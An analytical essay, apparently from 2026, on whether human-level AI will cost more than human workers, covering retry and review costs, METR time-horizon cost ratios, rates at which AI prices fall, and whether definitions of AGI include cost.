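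Such differences between tasks raise costs for a user who keeps retrying. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on half of all two-hour tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, a success takes 5.6 attempts on average, rather than the two expected if every task had a 50% chance. GPT-5's split between tasks it always solved and tasks it always failed seems to be typical. According to Zhao, 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. The table's figures are therefore too low for anyone who retries every task until it succeeds. A user can avoid much of the extra cost by giving up early on tasks the agent has almost no chance of solving.

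The comparison also favors the engineer, who never fails in this model. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and on somewhat more than a fifth of those that took 12 hours.

Checking the work can cost more than the AI does. If an engineer spends a tenth of the task's length reviewing each attempt, the review adds $12 to the AI's $4 for every hour of work. This cuts the AI's cost advantage from thirtyfold to 7.5-fold. The break-even task length falls from 10 hours to about 6 with a constant failure rate, or from 28 to about 12 with the Weibull curve. Even if the AI were free, the review alone would make it more expensive than the engineer on tasks longer than about 7 hours with a constant failure rate, or about 15 with the Weibull curve.

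Reviewing the work in stages can make long jobs affordable again. If the AI does a 40-hour job in 20 two-hour pieces, and the engineer reviews each attempt at a piece before the next one starts, the whole job costs about $1,280, roughly a quarter of the engineer's pay. All three rules give the same result for tasks as long as the time horizon, so the total doesn't depend on which one is used. But the job must divide cleanly into pieces that someone can judge one at a time. In research or design, a mistake in the first piece may not show up until the last.

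## The view that human-level AI will be cheap to run from the start

The expectation that human-level AI will be cheap to run predates reasoning models. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI will already have enough chips to run an enormous number of copies. If each copy can do a person's work, human-level work should become cheap almost immediately.

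### The chips left over from training

Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky on the danger of AI systems turning against people, puts numbers on this. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a chip. Drawing on a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. The computation used for training could then run a copy for

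10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing power used to train the first human-level AI could instead run several hundred million copies of it for a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. If the training computation cost a trillion dollars, each copy would cost about $3,200 a year, or 36 cents an hour running continuously. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, but using her estimate would raise the cost to only $3.60 an hour.

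*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) builds the same idea into an economic model of how quickly AI could take over cognitive work. Davidson counts a task as ready for automation only if AI can do it and there is enough computation to replace everyone who does it now. The second condition matters little in the model, because there is usually enough computation to run the necessary copies soon after AI can do the task. Under the model's default settings, training an AI that can do all cognitive work takes about ten trillion times as much computation as running one copy for a 2,000-hour working year.

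Actual language models have had much smaller ratios. Training a model on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one, so the computation that trained a model could generate about three times as many tokens as the model trained on. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, that is roughly 900 billion tokens, which would take one copy about 2,900 years to produce at ten tokens a second. By Davidson's estimates, the computation that trained GPT-4 could run one copy at that speed for about 95,000 years, or some 300,000 copies for as long as the training took.

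Davidson expected the number of copies to keep growing. A model with ten times as many adjustable numbers, trained on ten times as much data, takes 100 times as much computation to train but only ten times as much to run. The developer could therefore run ten times as many copies of each generation as of the one before, or 30 million copies two generations after GPT-4. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put the first population of human-level AIs at up to 100 million human equivalents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

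These estimates depend heavily on how the computation needed per token changes as models improve. Aschenbrenner assumed it would stay roughly flat, because GPT-4 cost less to use in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release. In that case, the chips used for a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, perhaps the largest possible by 2030, could run around six billion copies of the model, each producing ten words a second. If the computation per token instead grew in proportion to training computation, starting from GPT-3, the same chips could run only about 7,800 copies.

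### What inference scaling changes

All these estimates also assume that a human-level AI needs about as many tokens as a person reads, thinks or writes to do the same work. Inference scaling weakens this assumption, because an AI that reaches human level only by writing a hundred times as many tokens needs a hundred times as much computation for the same job.

Ord argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if developers scale up inference a hundredfold instead of pre-training, they can immediately put a new model to work on only 1% as many tasks. The cost of each task may rise by up to the same factor, so the first human-level systems might cost more than people for a while. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists the same two effects. Both apply to computation that customers use. If developers instead use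 the extra computation during training to make a model that needs less reasoning for each answer, the running cost need not rise.

In the trillion-dollar example, a hundredfold increase brings the AI's cost to $36 an hour, still well below the engineer's $120. The cost would have to rise more than 300-fold to match the engineer's. But a large surplus of chips also makes it more likely that someone will build a human-level system early, before it is cheap to run, because developers with spare computation have a reason to use it. In Davidson's model, developers can reach full automation sooner by spending heavily on running a less capable AI. This is one reason the model's median date for human-level AI was 2043, ten years earlier than in Cotra's framework.

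### Longer tasks or more expensive work

The argument from training is about how much work the chips could do, not whether AI work has been getting more expensive in practice. Rising bills don't settle that question, because longer tasks cost more whether a person or an AI does them. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, therefore distinguishes progress at a constant ratio of AI cost to human cost from progress that depends on raising that ratio.

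Suppose an engineer costs $120 an hour, and a model costs $3 to run on a task that takes the engineer one hour. If its successor costs $12 on a four-hour task, the next model could make a similar gain without getting closer to the price of human work. If the successor instead costs $6 on a harder one-hour task, the cost could double only four more times and stay below $120. Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 came at a constant ratio of AI cost to human cost, but illustrated this with invented data. It thought some advances, including those behind gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably came from spending much more relative to human cost.

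In 2026, an analyst tested this idea on METR's public data, estimating each run's cost ratio from its token count and the model's price. The main comparison uses only successful runs on tasks about 0.8 to 1.3 times as long as the model's 50% time horizon. For a model with a two-hour horizon, these are tasks that take people roughly one and a half to two and a half hours.

Models typically cost about 3% as much as a human, or $7 for a task that would take $240 of an engineer's time. This ratio showed no upward trend as time horizons grew from minutes to hours, and the result was the same with a wider or narrower range of tasks. Among successful runs, longer tasks had lower cost ratios than shorter ones, but the analyst thinks this is probably because models succeed only on the long tasks that happen to be cheap.

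The analyst then asked how much slower progress would have been if nobody had been willing to spend much. The affordable time horizon is the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing within a spending limit:

probability of an affordable success = probability of success × probability that a success costs less than the limit

If a model completes 70% of one-hour tasks and 80% of those successes cost less than the limit, it has a 56% chance of completing a one-hour task affordably, so its affordable horizon is more than an hour. The analyst fitted a separate curve to each factor because models are less likely to complete longer tasks, but when they do, the cost is more likely to be under the limit.

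With no spending limit, the horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. With a limit of 1/32 of the human cost, or $7.50 for a two-hour task, it has doubled almost as fast. Doubling times ranged from 3.0 to 3.3 months across all the limits, and from 2.8 to 3.1 months when the analyst required 80% reliability. The strictest limits excluded some models entirely, which left fewer data points, but enough recent models met them to continue the trend. If progress had depended on ever-higher spending, a fixed limit should have slowed it sharply.

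### Why the result differs from Ord's

Ord found much higher costs in data that also came from METR. The chart he used shows a model's horizon when METR limits spending on each task and counts unfinished runs as failures. Ord divided the spending limit by the horizon to get an hourly cost.

According to the analyst, Ord's method divides the cost of long tasks by the length of a shorter one. METR fits a single curve to each model's results on tasks of all lengths, so a success on an eight-hour task helps move the point where the curve crosses 50%, even if that point is at two hours. To reach its full horizon, a model therefore needs a spending limit high enough to cover successes on tasks much longer than that horizon.

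Suppose every task a model solves costs $4 per hour the task would take a human, so a four-hour task costs $16. If the model has to solve some four-hour tasks to reach a horizon of 1.6 hours, the spending limit per task must be at least $16. At that limit, Ord's method gives an hourly cost of $10 ($16 divided by 1.6 hours) instead of $4.

GPT-5 shows the same problem on a larger scale. Its successes on one- to two-hour tasks cost a median of $1.29, yet it needed a spending limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Above $10, its horizon rose from about two hours to a final 3.5 hours in METR's updated data, and most of that rise came from successes on tasks of four to 16 hours. The analyst applied a simplified version of Ord's method to a range of models and got hourly costs of $5 to $59, which were 9 to 64 times the median for successful tasks near the horizon.

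The difference in task length explains part of these large gaps, but a four-hour task is only 2.5 times as long as a 1.6-hour one. Much of the rest probably arises because a spending limit has to cover the most expensive successes, while a median doesn't depend on how expensive they are. A company paying for all its tasks would care about the average, but the analyst found that the average was also far below the figures from Ord's method.

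Ord's figures still indicate roughly how much a user must be prepared to spend on a single task to get a model's full measured performance, but they are a poor guide to the cost of a typical task. They are also a weak basis for a trend, because an error that varies from ninefold to 64-fold could by itself make some models look much more expensive than others. The analyst's comparison is better evidence on whether successful work has become more expensive relative to human work, because it covers more models, including newer ones, and measures the cost ratio directly.

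### From a successful run to usable work

A cost ratio based only on successes can make AI look cheaper than it is. When a model fails a task, nobody knows how many more tokens it would have needed, or whether more tokens would have helped at all. The 3% may therefore describe only the easier half of the work. The analyst's checks reduce this concern somewhat. Cost ratios stayed well below one at the 80% horizon, where models complete most tasks, although o1-preview and o1 were notably expensive there. Including failed runs raised the median ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, but barely changed it for most other models.

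The data near each horizon are also sparse. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models' horizons were between one and four hours in 2025 and METR had only 14 tasks of that length. If those tasks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the analyst's range would contain about five of them. METR has since updated its data, but a median from so few tasks could easily be off by a factor of two.

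Errors in the token costs probably matter less. METR's public data give only each run's total tokens, so the analyst assumed an equal split between input and output, which roughly matched the few tasks with exact costs. Some prices came from a reseller that charged twice Anthropic's price for one Anthropic model. METR also ran different models with different software, which makes comparisons less reliable. But the 3% estimate would have to be more than 30 times too low for the AI to cost as much as a person, and the trend would be wrong only if the errors grew or shrank steadily from one model to the next.

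Ordinary jobs are harder to judge than METR's tasks. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which people who maintain software projects reviewed code changes by recent AI agents that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. They would have rejected about half of the changes.

Suppose each attempt costs 3% of what an engineer would be paid for the task, half the attempts pass the tests, and half of those are good enough to use. A usable result then takes four attempts on average, which cost 12% of the engineer's pay. If the engineer reviews each attempt that passes, and each review takes a tenth of the time the engineer would need to do the task, the two reviews add 20%, for a total of 32%. Without automatic tests, the engineer has to review all four attempts, and the total is 52%. The AI would still be cheaper than the engineer, but by a factor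 of about two or three instead of about thirty, and most of the cost would be the engineer's time.

METR (2026) warns that tasks where reliability is critical and results are hard to check may be worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. With a constant failure rate, a model with a 16-hour horizon reaches 98% only on tasks of up to 28 minutes. With the Weibull curve and *k* = 0.6, the limit is about three minutes. METR adds that a model with twice the horizon might need half as many human interventions, but that each would probably take more work because the failures would be more complex.

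### Cheap research, up to a point

Newer evidence from AI research supports the low figure, at least where results are easy to check. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model. Each participant had up to 40 hours of computing time on one AI chip. The same AI assistant wrote all the code, so participants differed only in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted the results.

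The strongest model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, beat the best expert attempts. It reached the same results with less than half as much computing time, at about one thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's attempt. The size of its advantage in computing time is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15-fold to 4.37-fold. Jaffe and Sherburn also designed the problems to be easy to verify, with quick feedback. Even so, this separate test, with its own cost data, shows a model doing expert-level work at a small fraction of the human cost.

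AI looks less economical when people have already made the easy improvements. In July, METR (2026) tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated very roughly that human contributors needed 16 hours, or about $2,500, to make training 1% faster. It then measured each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and the agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

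The agents started from the contest's 78th record, and their expenditure horizons were between zero and $3,000. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made significant but modest improvements. In most runs, experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost. METR thinks better software could make the runs much cheaper, but probably wouldn't increase the largest speedup the agents achieved.

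An agent that can beat a person on a budget of $1,000 may not have ten times the advantage on a budget of $10,000. METR's explanation is that an agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement runs out of them, and running it again mostly finds the same ones. A model can therefore have a low average cost on the tasks it can do and a very high cost for the next improvement. The problems in TasteVal, by contrast, were new, so there were plenty of improvements left to find, and Opus 5.5 is a later model than any that METR reported on in July. METR expects that agents will eventually keep pace with people at any budget, at which point the expenditure horizon will no longer exist.

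The analyst who found the 3% figure accepts that the first human-level AI may still cost more than human workers, because a company could pay for much longer reasoning to get abilities that a cheaper run lacks. Human-level AI would then arrive earlier, but the cheap version would not be delayed, and the analyst expects it to follow soon afterwards.

Redwood Research gives an example of poor but still useful returns on easily checked tasks, in which the horizon doubles for every eightfold increase in computation. At that rate, raising spending from 3% to 100% of human cost would make the horizon about 3.2 times as long. As a rough estimate, if the horizon doubles every three months as models improve, models would reach that same horizon at 3% of human cost about five months later.

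## The view that a high first price would fall within a few years

Buyers can usually get the abilities of last year's best model for a fraction of last year's price. Jean-Stanislas Denain, who wrote Epoch AI's essay, bases the third view on this fall in price. Every model in Ord's comparison was among the best available when it came out, so Ord couldn't see how cheap the same abilities became afterwards.

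If prices fell fivefold a year, the slow end of Denain's range, the essay's $50,000 web interface would cost $2,000 after two years instead of $500. How long a buyer would have to wait depends on what makes AI cheaper and whether those causes last.

### Why the same work gets cheaper

Newer models often need fewer tokens. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini generated about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort got the same score with about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token was almost three times as expensive, so the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Comparing token prices alone would wrongly suggest that the cost had risen.

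Developers can train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Models can also now do more reasoning in the computation behind a single token, so they need fewer tokens. Denain warns that doing more reasoning per token may require larger models, which would cost more per token.

Model size largely determines the cost of a token. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues explain in *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* that each token requires arithmetic and memory traffic in proportion to the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) in use. Developers can get the same quality while using fewer parameters for each token. They can train a small model to imitate a large one's answers (distillation), or train a small model on far more data than usual. They can also divide a model into "experts" and use only a few of them for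 each token. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best freely downloadable models that could run on a consumer's graphics card were a year or less behind the best models of any kind.

Some of these savings on inference come from using more computation in training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference computation tenfold this way takes ten to a hundred times as much training computation. The extra training is worthwhile for a model with millions of users.

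Providers also find faster ways to run a given model. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass, which takes less time than generating them one by one. Other methods compress the stored results of earlier computation, or use only part of a long text to compute each new token.

Chips are also improving, perhaps by more than the usual measures suggest. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding from November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Counts of arithmetic operations leave out memory and communication between chips, which agents also depend on. These figures are for total capacity, not cost, but they suggest that the price of arithmetic understates how much newer chips help in running agents.

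The last cause is competition. A company that is the only one offering some ability can charge well above its costs until rivals catch up. Gundlach and colleagues point out that price cuts from competition must end when prices reach costs, whereas technical progress could continue for longer. If the first human-level AI is expensive partly because its seller has no rivals, that markup could disappear quickly without any technical progress.

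### Following the cheapest model

To measure the fall, researchers have to hold quality constant while models change. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, did this with a regression. They collected token prices from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. They then fitted an equation of the form

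log(cost of running the benchmark) = *a* + *b* × score + *c* × date

where the score is on a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient *c* captures how the cost of a given score changes with time. Their main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, since a buyer would have no reason to choose it.

The cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. It fell 11.7-fold a year on AIME-style mathematics problems and 4.7-fold on the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The evidence is weakest for SWE-bench Verified, which most resembles paid work. That estimate comes from only 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from a 32-fold annual fall to an annual rise of almost half.

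Gundlach and colleagues then tried to separate the causes of the decline. Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Among these models, the cost of a given score fell about 4.6-fold a year on the science test and 4.7-fold on mathematics. Hardware prices fell about 30% a year, which accounts for a factor of 1.4. That leaves a factor of roughly three for algorithms, which here include everything from better training data to faster serving. The cost for all models fell 2.5 times as fast as for open ones on mathematics, but only 1.2 times as fast on science. If competition explains the gap between all models and open ones, its effect varied greatly between the two tests over the same period.

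The threefold figure is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for the science test. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the estimate but objects that it covers only two benchmarks and a small fraction of open models over a short period. Gundlach and colleagues' earlier analysis, which used a different test, gave estimates from threefold to twelvefold, depending on the method.

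Costs fell much faster for higher scores. When Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by their science score, the price of the cheapest models fell 31-fold a year in the top band but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess, and found that the cost had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. The fall was 16- to 19-fold on mathematics and seven- to tenfold on games.

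In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of that work, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the cost of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it. Two years later, the rate is 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, then lose that premium to competition. High scores are mostly recent, so the top band would contain more scores whose cost is still falling at the fast early rate.

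In one of their examples, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at a cost of about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold drop.

Costs have fallen quickly on programming as well. In 2025, an analyst tested historical models on 19 unusual machine-learning problems that required writing and revising code. The cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months (1.7 to 2.4 months, depending on how the analyst fitted the line), which is roughly a 30- to 150-fold fall each year. Matching GPT-4's 2023 score had cost about $0.60, and by 2025 a small open model could do it for $0.0014. On a separate set of 225 programming exercises, the cost halved every 1.0 to 2.4 months, though the data covered little more than a year. For the first set, the analyst applied mid-2025 prices to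 earlier dates, which could distort the figures for open models because their prices change after release.

Artificial Analysis measures cost per task on a broader mix, a third of which is multi-step jobs. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* used that data to show that a level of performance that cost $1.22 per task in February 2026 cost $0.022 in August. CatalystNeuro, which builds software for neuroscience, also priced a job of its own, in which a model would read about 10,000 papers and check whether each had reused certain datasets. This would have cost several thousand dollars in March, but in August it cost a little over $100 with a model as capable as the best ones of that spring.

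In November, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol performed as well overall as GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Most of the saving came from Sol's token prices, which were one fifth of Astra's. But Sol's predecessor had the same token prices and scored only two points lower on Artificial Analysis's index, so most of the saving was available before GPT-6.2 came out. Comparing a company's most expensive model with a cheaper one from its next release can make costs seem to fall faster than they did.

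Trends measured over very short periods are even less reliable. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) tested language models on controlling robots and included the cost of failed attempts. The lowest average cost per completed subtask fell from $2.36 with a model released on July 9, 2026 to $0.38 with one released 55 days later. In the fitted trend, the cost halves every 23 days. At that rate, it would fall more than 50,000-fold in a year, which nobody should expect. The comparison also doesn't hold performance constant, so the cheaper model may have completed fewer subtasks.

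### Why one price index fell only 40% a year

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tried to build a price index that a government statistician could use to measure inflation. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with estimates of each model's ability, based on 4,605 benchmark scores, and used a regression to estimate how the price of a token changes when ability stays the same. Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price fell about 40% a year, or 1.67-fold, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

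Zhu followed individual models from month to month and found that their list prices fell only 7% a year. The average price of the models on sale rose slightly. The entire fall in the index came from new models that offered more ability at similar prices, so it happened in steps. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when Zhu's data first included models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

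This differs sharply from CatalystNeuro's 56-fold drop over almost the same months, but the two measure different things. Zhu's index averages over everything on sale, including models that no cost-conscious buyer would choose. Gundlach and colleagues also found slower falls when they included such models, 3.8-fold instead of 5.3-fold on the science test. Among open models the fall was only 1.2-fold, and the data are consistent with no fall.

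Averaging can't be the whole explanation, though. Zhu also tracked the price per token of the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability. That price fell 37% a year when the level was the January 2025 median. It fell faster when the level was the cutoff for the top quarter at that time, but even then the drop was only 57% a year, or 2.3-fold.

Much of the remaining difference may come from counting tokens instead of tasks. A price per token leaves out any saving from shorter answers, such as the one on FrontierMath. It can also overstate the fall in cost when newer models write longer answers. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the price per token for a given level of performance had fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, and 40-fold a year for GPT-4's performance on science questions. Denain considers this poor evidence on the cost of reaching a given ability,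 because it doesn't account for how much more reasoning models write. Gundlach and colleagues give the same reason for their lower estimates, and add that their data start later and cover many more models.

Zhu also tried to estimate the price per completed task, but the results were too uncertain to show whether it had fallen or risen. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. They also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data, so Zhu says they can't be used to test the 13-fold estimate. An earlier version of the index included August 2026 and showed a faster fall, but Zhu withdrew that figure because the source of the prices changed that month. The revised index ends in July, around the time OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, so it may miss the latest change in prices.

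The right measure for the affordability gap is the cost per task with the cheapest adequate model. Most estimates of how fast that cost falls are between fivefold and 13-fold a year, with faster falls over some shorter periods. Zhu's figure is more relevant to buyers who can't easily switch models. A company that built its software around one model and stayed with it would have seen almost no fall in token prices.

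### Records get dearer while old scores get cheaper

The same data contain some support for Ord. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. The questions and the time a person would need to answer them stayed the same, so longer tasks can't explain the rise. On the science test, the best models at a fixed cost improved about half as fast as those with no limit on cost. On mathematics and programming, limiting cost made much less difference.

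The cost of matching a given level of performance can fall while the cost of setting a new record rises. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of token prices falling tenfold while the next 1% improvement takes a hundred times as much inference. The new record then costs ten times as much as the old one did, while matching the old one costs a tenth of what it did originally.

But record scores were very cheap at first. For models that at some point offered the best score for their cost, the median cost of a complete run through the science test was eight cents, far less than an expert would charge to answer the questions. The cost of a record score could triple every year for several years before it came close to the human cost, but an 18-fold yearly rise can't last long.

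If records did become more expensive than people, the affordability gap would lengthen, as Ord fears. With the cost of a given ability falling tenfold a year, the gap would grow by about half a year for each year of progress if the ratio of record costs to human costs tripled annually, and by 1.26 years if that ratio rose 18-fold. Ord could therefore be right that everyday use falls further behind the best models, even if Denain is right that the wait for any particular ability is short.

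### How long the gap would last

The table shows how many years it would take an AI to cost the same as a person, for three starting costs. The figures come from applying the affordability gap formula to the measured rates.

| Yearly fall in cost | Source of the rate | Starts at 10 times a person's cost | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, top band of science scores | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
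| 13-fold | Roodman, five benchmarks | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, fast end | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 5-fold | Epoch AI, slow end | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 3-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 1.67-fold (40%) | Zhu, price per token | 4.5 | 9.0 | 13.5 |

At these rates, an AI that starts at a hundred times a person's cost would take between 16 months and nine years to match it. The two slowest rates are probably too slow for a buyer who can switch models, because the threefold rate leaves out better chips and Zhu's leaves out shorter answers. If the first human-level AI sold at close to cost, competitors would have no premium to remove, and the fall in price among open-weight models would be a better guide. At that rate, 4.6-fold a year, the AI would match a person's cost in three years.

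*From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes a similar estimate from the technical causes alone. It multiplies yearly improvements of 1.5-fold in hardware and threefold in algorithms, then rounds the result down to fourfold. At that rate, work that takes $1 billion of computation today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A price 100 times too high would fall to an affordable level in 3.3 years.

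All these figures assume that prices fall at a constant rate, but in Roodman and Bye's data they fall fastest at the start. Suppose the rate declines steadily (linearly in its logarithm) from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year over the first two years and then stays there. An AI that started at 100 times a person's cost would then reach parity in about 1.4 years, compared with 1.8 at a constant 13-fold a year. One that started at 10,000 times a person's cost would take 4.2 years instead of 3.6, because most of the wait would come after the fast phase. The early drop in prices therefore helps most when the first system is only moderately expensive.

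The table also leaves out people's time for checking the work, which won't get cheaper nearly as fast. This lengthens the gap only slightly. If a review takes a tenth of the time a person would need for the job, and the AI succeeds on the first attempt, the AI's own bill has to fall to 90% of the person's pay instead of 100%. At a tenfold yearly fall, that takes about two and a half weeks longer. Even a review that takes half the person's time adds less than four months. But as the AI's bill kept falling after that, the review would become nearly the whole cost, and the saving would stop growing.

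### What could slow the fall

Denain gives three reasons for caution. The first is that a model with too few parameters may not work well as a general agent, however its developer trains it. Nobody knows what the minimum is. Suppose a system initially costs a hundred times a person's pay, and the minimum size lets that cost fall only 30-fold. The system would still cost more than three times as much as the person, and chips that get 30% cheaper each year would take over three more years to close the gap. Developers could still save money in the meantime by making answers shorter or serving the model faster.

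The trade between training and inference may limit the fall in price sooner. If a developer has used most of its chips to train the first human-level AI, it can't immediately spend ten or a hundred times as much on training a smaller version. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computation is growing fourfold a year. If spending on training grew at that pace, a tenfold increase would take 1.7 years and a hundredfold increase 3.3 years, or somewhat less as chips improve. Until then, the developer would have to rely more on the other causes of falling prices.

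Costs also don't fall smoothly. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that in Epoch AI's report the cost of reaching a given result on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. Denain's threefold saving during 2025 compared two particular models, which may be why it doesn't show up in that series. A buyer waiting for one ability could see no change in its cost for a year, even if costs across abilities fell tenfold on average.

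Denain's other two concerns are that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and that benchmarks overstate their ability. A small model may learn to answer the kinds of questions found on tests without learning to handle unusual cases. If so, the price of useful work has fallen less than the price of a given test score. GPT-6.2 Sol, which matched GPT-6 Astra overall, scored three points lower than its own predecessor on Artificial Analysis' tests of coding agents, mainly because it more often omitted key facts when answering questions about code.

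Models may also have seen some of the test questions in training. Zhu found signs of this in six of the nine benchmarks that could be checked. Leaving those six out barely changed the ranking of the models, but it slowed the fall in the index from 40% a year to about 29%, with an interval that included no fall. The ranking can stay nearly the same because the problem mostly affects the apparent gaps between models. If it inflates the lead of newer models over older ones, the cost of reaching a given level of real ability has fallen less than the cost of reaching a given score.

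Some real work has become cheaper just as quickly, such as CatalystNeuro's reading of 10,000 papers. But reading papers for one particular fact is a narrow task, and a cheap model can do it well without being able to do a researcher's whole job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, so the affordability gap for that kind of work hasn't yet begun.

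## Whether cost belongs in the definition of human-level AI

Some of the disagreement over whether the first human-level AI will be expensive comes from differing definitions. If an AI must cost no more than a person to count as human-level, then by definition no human-level AI can cost more than a person. Two people could expect the same systems at the same prices and still disagree, because only one of them includes cost in the definition. Most of the competing definitions are of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for much the same thing.

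### Which definitions include cost

The plainest cost condition comes from surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The first survey in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), used the same condition because machines that did everything more cost-effectively than humans would have profound social consequences. But *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, used "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that could carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person, regardless of cost.

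OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The definition doesn't mention price. A system that did better work at 50 times the cost would outperform people in one sense, but few employers would choose it. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the launch of GPT-6 Astra the start of an "AGI era". EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that the published results did not establish whether the model met the charter's standard.

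Researchers at Google DeepMind leave cost out of the definition. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) ranks systems by how they compare with skilled adults. A "Competent AGI" performs at or above the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, and demonstrating that performance is enough to qualify. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) proposes comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, on ten faculties such as memory and reasoning. It proposes measuring speed separately because speed depends partly on hardware.

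*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines the term as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Speed makes up a tenth of the score, and cost is not included. The paper calls this "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and uses a separate term, Replacement AI, for systems that do almost all tasks better and more affordably than people. Cost can still matter indirectly, because providers charge more to run the same model faster, so a system might earn its points for speed only at a higher price.

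*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes cost in its definition of a "superhuman coder". Using 5% of its computing budget, a company must be able to run 30 copies of the AI for every research engineer it employs. Each copy must complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 1,000 engineers and a computing budget of $10 billion a year would get the output of 900,000 top engineers for $500 million a year, or about $560 each. The threshold depends on the company's budget as well as on the technology. If the budget doubled, an AI twice as expensive would qualify.

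Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the group's newer milestone, the Automated Coder, arrives when the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding. They don't specify a price or speed, but the company would presumably consider both in making that choice.

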